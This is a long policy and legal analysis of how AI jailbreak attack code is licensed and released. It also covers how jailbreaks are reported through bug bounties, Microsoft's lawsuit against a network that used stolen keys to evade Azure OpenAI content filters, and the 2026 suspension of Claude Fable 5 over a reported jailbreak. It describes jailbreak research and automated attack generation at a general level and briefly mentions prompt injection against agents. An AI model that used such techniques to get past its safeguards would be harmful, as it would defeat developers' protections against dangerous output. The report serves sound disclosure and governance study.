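All these copyright remedies require a valid copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights probably have none, because a copyrighted work needs a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training just as well. They add that weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the Copyright Act doesn't protect procedures or methods of operation.

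A reasonable objection is that courts protect object code even though hardly anyone can read it, and that downloading weights copies the whole file, not just an idea in it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, while no programmer wrote an earlier version of the weights.

The United States protects a collection by copyright only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Model weights may not qualify as a protected collection of training data, because most developers gather their data automatically from the web. The software that loads and runs a model is more likely to be protected by copyright, but users can usually replace it with other software.

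Henderson and Lemley think copyright in model weights is unlikely, though a judge might see more human creativity in training than they do. If they are right, the owner of an open-weight model can't use copyright to enforce the conditions in its RAIL licence. Those conditions are then contractual promises at best, and people who got their copy from someone else may never have agreed to them.

### Copyright in attack code

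Copyright protects attack code that a researcher wrote as soon as the researcher saves it, as with any other software. A licence on attack code therefore has a stronger basis in copyright than the licences on most AI models. However, copyright does not cover the attack method or the parts of a program that its function dictates, so it may protect little of a short script.

Translating the code line by line into another programming language probably still infringes copyright, but writing a new program from the paper does not. AI coding assistants have made writing a new program much quicker.

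Copyright may protect a long jailbreak prompt that a person wrote. A string of characters that a program found by automatic search probably has no human author, and copyright doesn't cover very short phrases.

### Code written by AI

A researcher who asked an AI model to write the attack code may hold copyright in little of it. The Copyright Office said in March 2023 that it would not register material a machine had produced without a human's creative control, and that a prompt alone will often not provide this control. People can still claim what they added themselves. That year, the Office registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* as a whole but refused to protect its individual images, which an image generator had made. Applicants must disclose the parts that AI generated and leave them out of the claim.

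The courts have agreed that a work needs a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal trial court ruled in 2023 that a picture had no copyright because its owner, Stephen Thaler, had named an AI system as its only author. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the ruling in March 2025. Because Thaler had claimed no part in making the picture, the courts didn't decide how much human work is enough.

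In software, these rules would probably protect sections that a researcher wrote, substantial edits to the AI's code, and a creative choice and arrangement of the parts. They would probably not protect a function that a model wrote after a one-line request. Other people could copy that function for any purpose, whatever the licence said, because there would be no copyright to license. A researcher who wants to rely on a licence should therefore keep a record of which parts a person wrote. Many researchers won't keep one, although a company accused of infringement would have good reason to ask for it.

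### How many projects use these licences

RAIL licences spread quickly after BigScience and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted them in 2022. McDuff and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the licences, counted them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

| Date | Projects with a RAIL licence | Share of projects with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
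| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

These figures overstate how many people chose a RAIL licence on its merits. Anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion must keep its restrictions, and text-to-image models were the most common type under a RAIL licence. RAIL licences also ranked lower by downloads than by number of projects, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

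*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) later counted a wider category that includes other AI-specific licences. It found licences in this category on 19 percent of the roughly 605,000 models that listed a licence in April 2025. These counts cover models, so they are weak evidence of how often researchers put RAIL licences on attack code.

### Licence drift

Jewitt and colleagues also found that a licence's restrictions often disappear when other people build on the model, which they call "licence drift". They collected records of 1.6 million models, picked the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. After checking that the programs ran the models, they compared the model's licence with the project's for each of 362,424 links between models and projects.

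They judged that 35.5 percent of these links conflicted with the model's licence. Among links from models with AI-specific licences, they found that only 0.4 percent led to a project with the same kind of licence. These figures measure different things. The first covers models with any kind of licence, including permissive ones that are easy to satisfy, while the second covers only models with AI-specific licences and counts matching licence types rather than conflicts. A project can put its own code under the MIT licence and still comply, as long as it passes on the model's restrictions.

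The first figure, 35.5 percent, also depends heavily on the rules used to define a conflict. The researchers found conflicts in only 3.2 percent of cases at the same stage when they applied a European Commission table of compatible licences. That figure is probably too low, because the table was designed for ordinary software and largely misses restrictions on use. The 35.5 percent figure may be too high, because a program that names a model may only download it from Hugging Face each time it runs, and it is debatable whether the program's author has then distributed the model.

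The audit is good evidence that developers rarely carry AI licence terms into their own projects. About 85 percent of the conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence and a project with a permissive one. The researchers' software could fix 86.4 percent of all the conflicts by suggesting a different licence for the project, so developers were probably careless more often than defiant.

The audit doesn't measure how many people used a model for a forbidden purpose, because a project with the wrong licence may be a harmless photo editor and a fraudster may leave the licence file unchanged. Attack code is likely to lose its licence terms in much the same way, because people build new jailbreak tools from parts of old ones.

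### Lawsuits over forbidden uses

Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2025, knew of no company that had sued to enforce the responsible-use terms on its model. They thought companies had had the opportunity. The licences for Stable Diffusion's models contain terms that would forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people had made such images with the models, but no private lawsuit followed. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered to make such images, but relied on California's law against unfair business practices rather than on a model's licence.

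Companies have done more to enforce use restrictions where they could act without going to court. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, because its rules forbade that use. OpenAI could do this because the chatbot ran on its model through an account.

Some of these companies are among the richest in the world, so the cost of a lawsuit doesn't fully explain the lack of cases. Henderson and Lemley suggest that the companies may fear the consequences of winning. AI developers train their models on text from websites whose terms often forbid it. If a court held that such terms bind everyone who visits a site, website owners could use the ruling against the developers. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak tool has less reason to fear such a ruling, but would have much less money to bring a lawsuit.

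### The case for unenforced licences

Supporters of RAIL licences expect them to influence people who will never be sued. McDuff and colleagues argue that legislation takes years while new models appear every month, and that developers know the weaknesses of their own models better than legislators do. For example, the makers of an error-prone translation system could allow it for holiday conversations but forbid it for medical documents. The RAIL Initiative describes licences as part of a wider system that includes ethical charters and published descriptions of each model's limits.

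A licence may also change what the publisher does. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had used one, and a common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about misuse. A licence makes publishing easier for a developer who would otherwise keep everything private. That is a benefit if the licence restrains users. If it doesn't, a false sense of security has led the developer to release something risky, which is one of Henderson and Lemley's main concerns.

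Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can influence people without being enforced in court. A company may obey a doubtful term because even winning a lawsuit is expensive, and research on contracts has found that people feel they should keep agreements that courts would not enforce. One news report said that a prominent researcher had left Google because it trained a model on output from OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Google denied the training, and the researcher soon returned. The rule protected OpenAI from competitors, but the story suggests that some people in the field take such terms seriously.

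Programmers mostly fail to pass on the terms of RAIL licences, and this licence drift makes it harder to believe that the licences have set a strong norm among them. They might still avoid the forbidden uses, but there is little evidence either way. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) examined the licences of 1.7 million models and argued that the field needs new tools to find out whether users follow the restrictions. A convincing test would compare misuse of similar models with and without a RAIL licence.

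### One breach by each of the four users

Suppose a researcher writes a jailbreak tool by hand, registers the copyright and posts the tool on GitHub under a RAIL source-code licence. The licence forbids criminal use and requires anyone who shares the tool to impose the same ban on recipients.

If a company copies the tool into a security product it sells and deletes the licence, it has distributed the code without meeting a condition of the licence, much as Katzer's company did. The researcher then has a strong infringement claim, with the product as evidence. A letter from the researcher's university would probably be enough, because restoring the licence file costs far less than a lawsuit. The company's customers would then at least receive the list of forbidden uses.

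A careless hobbyist gets the tool from a forum where someone has removed the licence. He uses it to make a chatbot write threatening messages, which he sends to a classmate as a joke. He never agreed to the terms, so there is no contract to enforce, and under *MDY*, using the tool for threats is probably not infringement either. The researcher could ask the forum to remove its copy, and the school or the police could deal with the threats without any licence. The hobbyist might have hesitated if he had found the original and read its terms, but a plain notice might have had the same effect.

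An anonymous criminal downloads the original tool and uses it to make a hosted model write emails for a bank fraud. This breaks the licence, but the researcher will probably never hear about it, because the tool needs no control server like those that exposed users of Cobalt Strike. The model's developer may close the account, whether or not the tool has a licence. If the police identify the criminal, prosecutors will charge fraud and won't need the researcher's copyright.

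A foreign state could have its programmers read the researcher's paper and write their own version of the tool. The licence wouldn't apply to them because they would have copied no protected code. If they copied the tool instead, the state would probably claim immunity from a lawsuit in an American court. Meta has already faced a similar breach of its terms, which forbid military use of Llama 2. In 2024, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army described a military chatbot they had built on the model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

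## Research-only notices on AI attack code, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and three other institutions published a program on GitHub that generated jailbreaks automatically. They released it under the MIT licence, and its GitHub description did not limit how people could use it. Researchers who later published similar work have added notices and application forms, or kept part of the work private. An application form changes who gets the material. A research-only notice beside an MIT licence creates no legal duty, though it may still influence cautious users.

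### Reasons for release

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their paper and code could help people produce harmful content. They still thought it right to publish everything, because the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared, and any dedicated team would eventually find them. Before publishing, they notified the companies whose models they had attacked.

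Zou and colleagues also thought the extra harm would be small "for the time being", since people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, and they expected the risks to grow once models began acting on their own. They were judging the models of 2023, but code stays online as models improve. In August 2024 the team released a faster version that was easier to use. By April 2025 their original repository had 519 forks, which are copies that other GitHub users make under their own accounts, so deleting the original would no longer have achieved much.

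Two groups published in 2024 but withheld the parts that would have helped unskilled users most. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks based on ordinary persuasion in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They published their findings because a Reddit user had already tried the idea and they doubted that many untrained people could use it on a large scale. However, they withheld a model they had trained that made such use easy, along with the related code.

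The other group, at Ohio State University, built on the 2023 program to train a model that could produce hundreds of jailbreak prompts within minutes. OSU NLP Group's *AmpleGCG* (2024) includes the code but not the trained model, which the researchers feared could "rapidly compromise the safety" of many other models. They later offered millions of prompts to researchers who applied, arguing that trustworthy AI systems need to withstand such prompts.

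All three groups said that publishing would help make models safer. They disagreed about whether that required handing over a finished tool.

### Licences, notices and access compared

Other projects restrict use or access in different ways. *JailbreakLLM*, a little-known GitHub tool by demianarc, has both an MIT licence and a notice restricting its purpose. *JailbreakQR* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *GuidedBench* offer data for judging whether jailbreaks have worked, but users must first apply or accept conditions. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests models with jailbreaks that it does not publish.

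| Release | Licence or agreement | Notice or stated purpose | Access and material held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, attack code | MIT | No notice | Open |
| Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench | MIT | No notice | Open, including working prompts |
| demianarc, attack tool | MIT | Authorised security testing and education only | Open |
| OSU NLP Group, attack code and model | RAIL licences for code, data and model | Research only, for the model and prompts | Code open; model and prompts on application |
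| Zeng and colleagues, attack code | Release form for withheld material | Safety studies | Part of the code open; trained model and full code held back |
| Zeng and colleagues' *Persuasive-Jailbreaker-Data Dataset License Agreement* | Agreement accepted by clicking | Research and commercial development | Login and contact details required |
| Chu and colleagues, evaluation data | Data use agreement | Assessing jailbreaks | Institutional email or researcher ID required |
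| *GuidedBench*, evaluation data | Conditions accepted after login | Safety testing, education and defensive research | Users must explain their plans |
| MLCommons, jailbreak benchmark | None offered for the attacks | Measuring resistance to jailbreaks | Attack prompts private |

These nine releases are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is. Three of them use the MIT licence. The two academic projects among those three are the best known, and neither has a research-only notice. The academic groups that worried most about misuse relied on controlling access.

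Only the Ohio State group in the table uses RAIL licences, and it chose separate versions for its code, data and model, as the RAIL Initiative intends. But its code extends the 2023 program, which is still available under the MIT licence. Anyone who wants to avoid the RAIL terms can start from the original program and write their own additions.

### A research-only notice beside an MIT licence

The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains a copy of the software deal in it "without restriction", which includes using, changing and selling it. Its one condition is that copies must include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Someone who includes both complies with the licence, whether they use the code to test their own chatbot or to commit fraud.

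A notice in a project's description doesn't remove the permission its licence gives. demianarc's notice limits the tool to "authorized security testing and educational purposes only", but the MIT licence has no such condition, and users don't promise anything by downloading the tool. If the author sued a fraudster for misusing it, the fraudster could point to the permission in the licence. The fraud would be a crime with or without the notice.

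An author could fairly argue that a court should read the licence and the notice together, because they come from the same person, and assume that the word "only" was meant to have an effect. But the court would have to find a restriction in a licence that grants permission without one, and courts often interpret unclear terms against the person who wrote them.

The argument is even weaker against people who got the code second-hand. The licence's only condition is that every copy include the permission text, so a programmer who takes one file for a new project can keep the licence, drop the research-only notice and still comply fully.

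An author who wants to impose a duty therefore has to replace the MIT licence, for example with a responsible-use licence. But the new licence would probably not affect people who already received the code under the old one.

Notices often add that the author is not responsible for misuse. The MIT licence already disclaims liability to the user, so this statement adds little. Neither disclaimer binds a fraud victim who never used the software or agreed to its terms.

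### What a notice can still do

A notice about authorised testing can help show a lawful purpose under the laws on hacking tools, provided the rest of the project looks like research.

A notice can also warn users. It may prompt a student who has never thought about permission to ask whether testing a company's chatbot is allowed. demianarc also tells users not to put the tool on a public website, because it has no login and strangers could run up costs. That advice protects the users themselves, so it will probably change more behaviour than the request to use the tool only for authorised testing.

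These notices may have their strongest effect on companies. A lawyer who sees "educational purposes only" has a reason to refuse a tool that engineers want to build into a product, even if a court would uphold the MIT licence over the notice. The lawyer may not want to spend money finding out, and a customer might later ask why the company ignored the warning. The author could solve this by giving permission in an email.

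A research-only notice works only if somebody reads it. Many companies use software that checks licence files automatically, which may record "MIT" and approve the code despite the notice. A notice can also lead a careful security firm to reject a tool that would have helped it test its own products, while a criminal uses the tool anyway.

### Release on request

An application form avoids the conflict between a research-only notice and the MIT licence, because users get nothing until they accept the author's terms. Zeng and colleagues asked researchers to sign a release form for their jailbreak data and reserved the right to refuse or end access at any time. The OSU NLP Group also made access provisional and left the decision to its own researchers.

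The agreement for the persuasion data gives the researchers unusually strong rights. Users may not pass the data on to anyone. The researchers can end the agreement for any reason, and can require users to delete every copy and confirm in writing that they have done so. These terms mostly control who holds the data. The agreement allows commercial use, so it isn't a research-only licence.

Because users click to accept the terms and leave contact details, the researchers have a much stronger contract claim than someone who only posts a notice. They also know whom to ask if the data leaks, although they may not be able to tell which user leaked it.

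Whether a form keeps out bad users depends on how carefully someone checks the answers. Chu and colleagues require either an institutional email address or an ORCID iD, a free identifier for researchers, and do not let rejected applicants reapply. The email address is useful evidence of who somebody is, but the ORCID iD is weaker evidence because anyone can register for one. *GuidedBench* asks applicants how they plan to use the data, which a dishonest applicant can answer with a plausible paragraph.

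A form will still stop many careless hobbyists, but also some honest people. An independent researcher without a university address may struggle to get access, and a small academic team may stop answering requests when its members change jobs. A criminal could pretend to be a student or look for a leaked copy, as criminals did with Cobalt Strike.

Both 2024 groups also published material that made their restrictions easier to avoid. The Ohio State researchers withheld their trained model but told readers they could train a similar one with the public code. In April 2024, Zeng and colleagues released another way to generate their prompts without the restricted examples. Someone with enough skill could avoid the application form in either case, but the form still kept the ready-made model and examples from people without that skill.

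Restrictions can be temporary. In October 2024, Zeng and colleagues made their data easier to get because the attack had become less effective in the months since they disclosed it. This seems sensible, since other researchers eventually get the evidence, by which time the attack is less useful to attackers. Temporary restrictions work less well for open-weight models, because old copies remain vulnerable.

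### Private prompts and replication

MLCommons went further and kept its attack prompts private. The first draft of its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts. MLCommons reported that 35 of them received lower safety grades under attack than under normal conditions, but it didn't name them. It said it hid the attacks because publishing them could help people misuse models and could spoil the benchmark.

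The second reason applies even to harmless prompts. If developers can see the prompts, they can train a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. A benchmark that companies use to compare products needs some protection against this.

Independent researchers can't see the prompts and answers, so they have to trust MLCommons' grading. MLCommons reported that the automated judge in version 0.5 of its benchmark passed 17.1 percent of unsafe answers and failed 29.7 percent of safe ones, but they can't check whether those errors were more common for some attacks than for others.

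Chao and colleagues, by contrast, made JailbreakBench's prompts, answers and scoring software public so that others could repeat the experiments. They said other teams, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, began using the material within two months. They also found that one set of published prompts now worked on OpenAI's models only about 5 percent of the time, probably because of safety patches. Public prompts can therefore lose much of their value to an attacker fairly quickly, at least against a hosted model.

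MLCommons (2026) acknowledged the problem with replication in February. It complained that organisations were testing models against different, informal sets of attacks, and said it would develop attack code that others could audit and use to regenerate its tests. It need not publish everything to do this, since approved auditors could check the private prompts while everyone else saw the method and a few retired examples. Ordinary researchers would then get less than JailbreakBench gives them, but that may be reasonable if the prompts make models produce information about weapons.

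### Rebuilding attack code from papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could automatically rebuild 30 published attacks, eight of them from the papers alone, although having the original code improved the results.

In 2023, a researcher who published a paper but withheld the program could expect many readers to lack the skill or patience to write their own. An AI agent can now do much of that work, which weakens any restriction that applies only to code. The rebuilt program may also fall outside the original licence.

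Withholding code still limits misuse somewhat, since some people won't bother to rebuild it and a rebuilt version may work less well. But a researcher who seriously fears misuse also has to consider how much the paper itself explains, even though leaving out details would make the work harder to check.

Restricting access to trained models and collections of prompts may remain useful for longer than restricting the code, because someone who rebuilds the code may still have to spend money and time to produce the models and prompts.

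### Conference rules

Researchers also have to satisfy the conferences that publish their work. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted JailbreakBench, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they have released their code and data. It encourages release but accepts "no" as an answer, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must also answer questions about harmful uses and about safeguards on models or data with a high risk of misuse. The checklist's guidance mentions usage rules and access limits as possible safeguards.

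Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their research. It also expects them to share code and data by default, though they can withhold material, such as a dangerous tool, if they explain why.

These rules leave most of the decision to authors and reviewers. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the AmpleGCG paper in 2024 even though the group had withheld its trained model, so controlled access does not necessarily prevent publication.

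An ethics statement may also change very little. In theirs, Fang and colleagues admit that their system could make attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. They call for "responsible deployment and release practices" without saying what those are, and their paper links to the system's code on GitHub. A conference that wanted more could ask authors what specific material they had withheld, who could get it and when they would review the decision, since reviewers could at least check those answers.

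### Microsoft's lawsuit against toolmakers

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over tools for bypassing AI safeguards. It could sue without relying on the toolmakers' licences. The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company described as important to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court made the case public in January 2025.

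Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole API keys, the codes that customers' programs use to identify themselves, and used them to access its Azure OpenAI Service. One of their programs let people generate images with the stolen keys without writing any code. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Some of the code was in public repositories on GitHub. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported that members of the group sold access to the accounts along with instructions for making forbidden content.

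Microsoft sued under federal laws against computer intrusion, bypassing copyright protections, trademark abuse and racketeering. It also brought two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with its property and its contracts. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again.

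The stolen keys make this case very different from one against a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account and publishes attack code. Microsoft sued three users for allegedly entering its systems unlawfully, even though they did not appear to have made any forbidden images.

Microsoft argued that its content filters were copyrighted software, and that the defendants had broken the 1998 copyright law used against Eric Corley partly by getting around them. If a court accepted that argument on its own, a company might use it against someone who jailbroke a model through a paid account, though the claim would be much less certain than one based on stolen keys.

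None of Microsoft's claims depended on a notice or licence attached to the tools. A notice about authorised testing would hardly have helped people accused of using other companies' keys. A responsible-use licence would hardly have helped Microsoft either, because the right to enforce it would have belonged to the toolmakers Microsoft was suing.

The seizure disrupted the group. Microsoft told The Record that members began blaming one another, and that some suspected members emailed the company to accuse others. People in the group's online channels also posted the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it was pursuing the named defendants partly to deter others. Deterrence is hard to measure, and a judgment from Virginia may be difficult to enforce in Iran or Vietnam, but taking the website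 offline did not require the defendants' cooperation or names.

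## How jailbreaks are reported to developers, 2023 to 2026

Software companies have handled reports of security flaws for decades, often through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. AI companies set up bug bounties for their websites and apps but mostly excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but they choose who can take part and require secrecy. In June 2026 the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by restricting the model, and Anthropic afterwards opened a reporting channel with much looser terms.

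### Paid programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI launched a bug bounty in April 2023. It offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for jailbreaks, according to The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*. Jailbreaks were so easy to find at the time that paying for each one would have been expensive.

In August 2024, Anthropic began testing a programme that paid invited participants to report jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic paid only for universal jailbreaks, especially in areas such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons. It ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for other organisations.

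In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its unreleased classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the company kept the programme invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. The programme closed after a few days, and participants moved to a new one covering Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or forums, so it could learn of a jailbreak even if the person who found it never contacted the company.

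OpenAI followed in July 2025 with a bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry with a single jailbreak prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts. It ran a similar contest with five questions for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

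In March 2026, OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems. It pays for flaws such as hidden text that reliably tricks an AI agent into leaking its user's data. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may consider a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a clear fix (OpenAI, 2026). Someone with a universal jailbreak for biology therefore has to apply to the private programme.

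### The secrecy terms

The non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in Anthropic's private programme may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's express agreement, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

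There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An attacker could use a working prompt until the developer blocks it, and an answer about making a pathogen remains dangerous even after that. But these reasons don't justify hiding that somebody found a universal jailbreak and the company took three months to fix it. Customers and governments would want to know that, and disclosing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

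The agreements also make it harder to warn other companies. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the NDAs allow a participant to tell the second company. If the NDAs forbid it, a researcher who reports the flaw to OpenAI and collects the reward may be unable to warn Google.

Some researchers dislike these terms enough to stay away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own flaws, especially when it might not pay. Hacker News users made similar complaints about the GPT-5.5 contest. One said the subject was close to their interests but an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled people the terms put off, and neither company's published terms give the number of applicants.

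### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google announced a new bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the bounty excluded jailbreaks, though Google still encouraged researchers to report them. Google said a bounty was the wrong format for problems with a model's answers, because fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks once given a few examples.

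They also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out whether anyone acted on the report. Another form is for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that it may not act on these reports. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to explain a method that would produce many such answers, which is what Google's engineers would need to know.

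Meta says its bounty covers security bugs in its products. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) found that, for AI models, the bounty covered privacy or security problems, such as extracting someone's personal data from a model's training material. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. Even if Meta accepted jailbreak reports for its open-weight Llama models, those reports would help only with future versions and the copies Meta runs itself.

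SpaceXAI has an email address for jailbreaks, separate from its bounty. In early 2026 the company, then called xAI, offered up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw and told people with jailbreaks to write to its safety team. The bounty's terms still included that instruction in August. Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report went to this address and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. If a company records a warning and a jailbreak later helps someone commit an attack, victims can use the record to argue that the company was negligent. This incentive is real, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced SpaceXAI, and an understaffed safety team would send the same automated reply.

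A company that lists jailbreaks as "out of scope" may therefore still accept reports of them, but it won't pay for them, and the promises in its bounty, such as a reply within a few days, may not apply. Anthropic's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere to go. The address in the bounty's terms of May 2026 differs from the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which makes it harder for someone without a contact at the company to report an urgent problem.

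### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak also admits to a breach of contract. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith, is meant to remove the fear of these consequences.

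Anthropic has promised not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of its public bounty. They must avoid harming its systems, take only the data they need to prove the flaw, make no threats, and wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else. These terms are reasonable for ordinary security flaws. Anthropic also says it will never stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

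The promise is much less certain to cover jailbreaks. It protects research that follows the policy, but the bounty's terms put jailbreaks out of scope, and Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic also decides, at its sole discretion, whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise concerns legal action, so it may not stop the company from closing an account. Researchers who are unsure whether their work complies could write to Anthropic before starting, as its policy suggests.

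In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader arrangement in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would follow agreed rules when testing AI systems and report flaws on a standard form. Companies would run disclosure programmes that covered a wide range of flaws and included a legal safe harbour. The paper also proposed a way to send one report to everyone affected by a flaw, because several companies may build products on the same model or share the same weakness.

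In January 2026, HackerOne released the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This addresses the usage-policy problem directly, but adoption is voluntary and covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests models from several companies may be protected for only some of them.

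### The release and suspension of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent everyone else from using those abilities. The company had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch.

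Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said that none had found a universal jailbreak, though they had found more limited ones. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for the model reported that AISI had jailbroken it within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer automated tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find more jailbreaks.

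**Between 9 and 12 June.** Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team alerted the White House. CNAS says officials also heard about jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic first and, if so, how long Anthropic had to respond.

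At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government that barred every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from both models. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the directive was the first export control to target specific AI models and that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign-born staff.

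The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but said it would comply.

### The dispute over severity

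The administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". The partner's credibility is a reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't establish how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to immediately fix the flaw and take the model offline. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards would lead to a larger one, given the underlying model's abilities.

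Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Based on a report it believed was behind the directive, Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release anything.

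On 15 June Moussouris, who now runs the security firm Luta Security, supported much of this account. She told The Register that the supposed jailbreak was a plain request to fix code, and that she was the only outside expert who had read the research paper (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*). She is a respected authority on flaw reporting and had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, since she had criticised the kind of NDA it used.

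Anthropic gave more detail at the end of the month, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the 12 June statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

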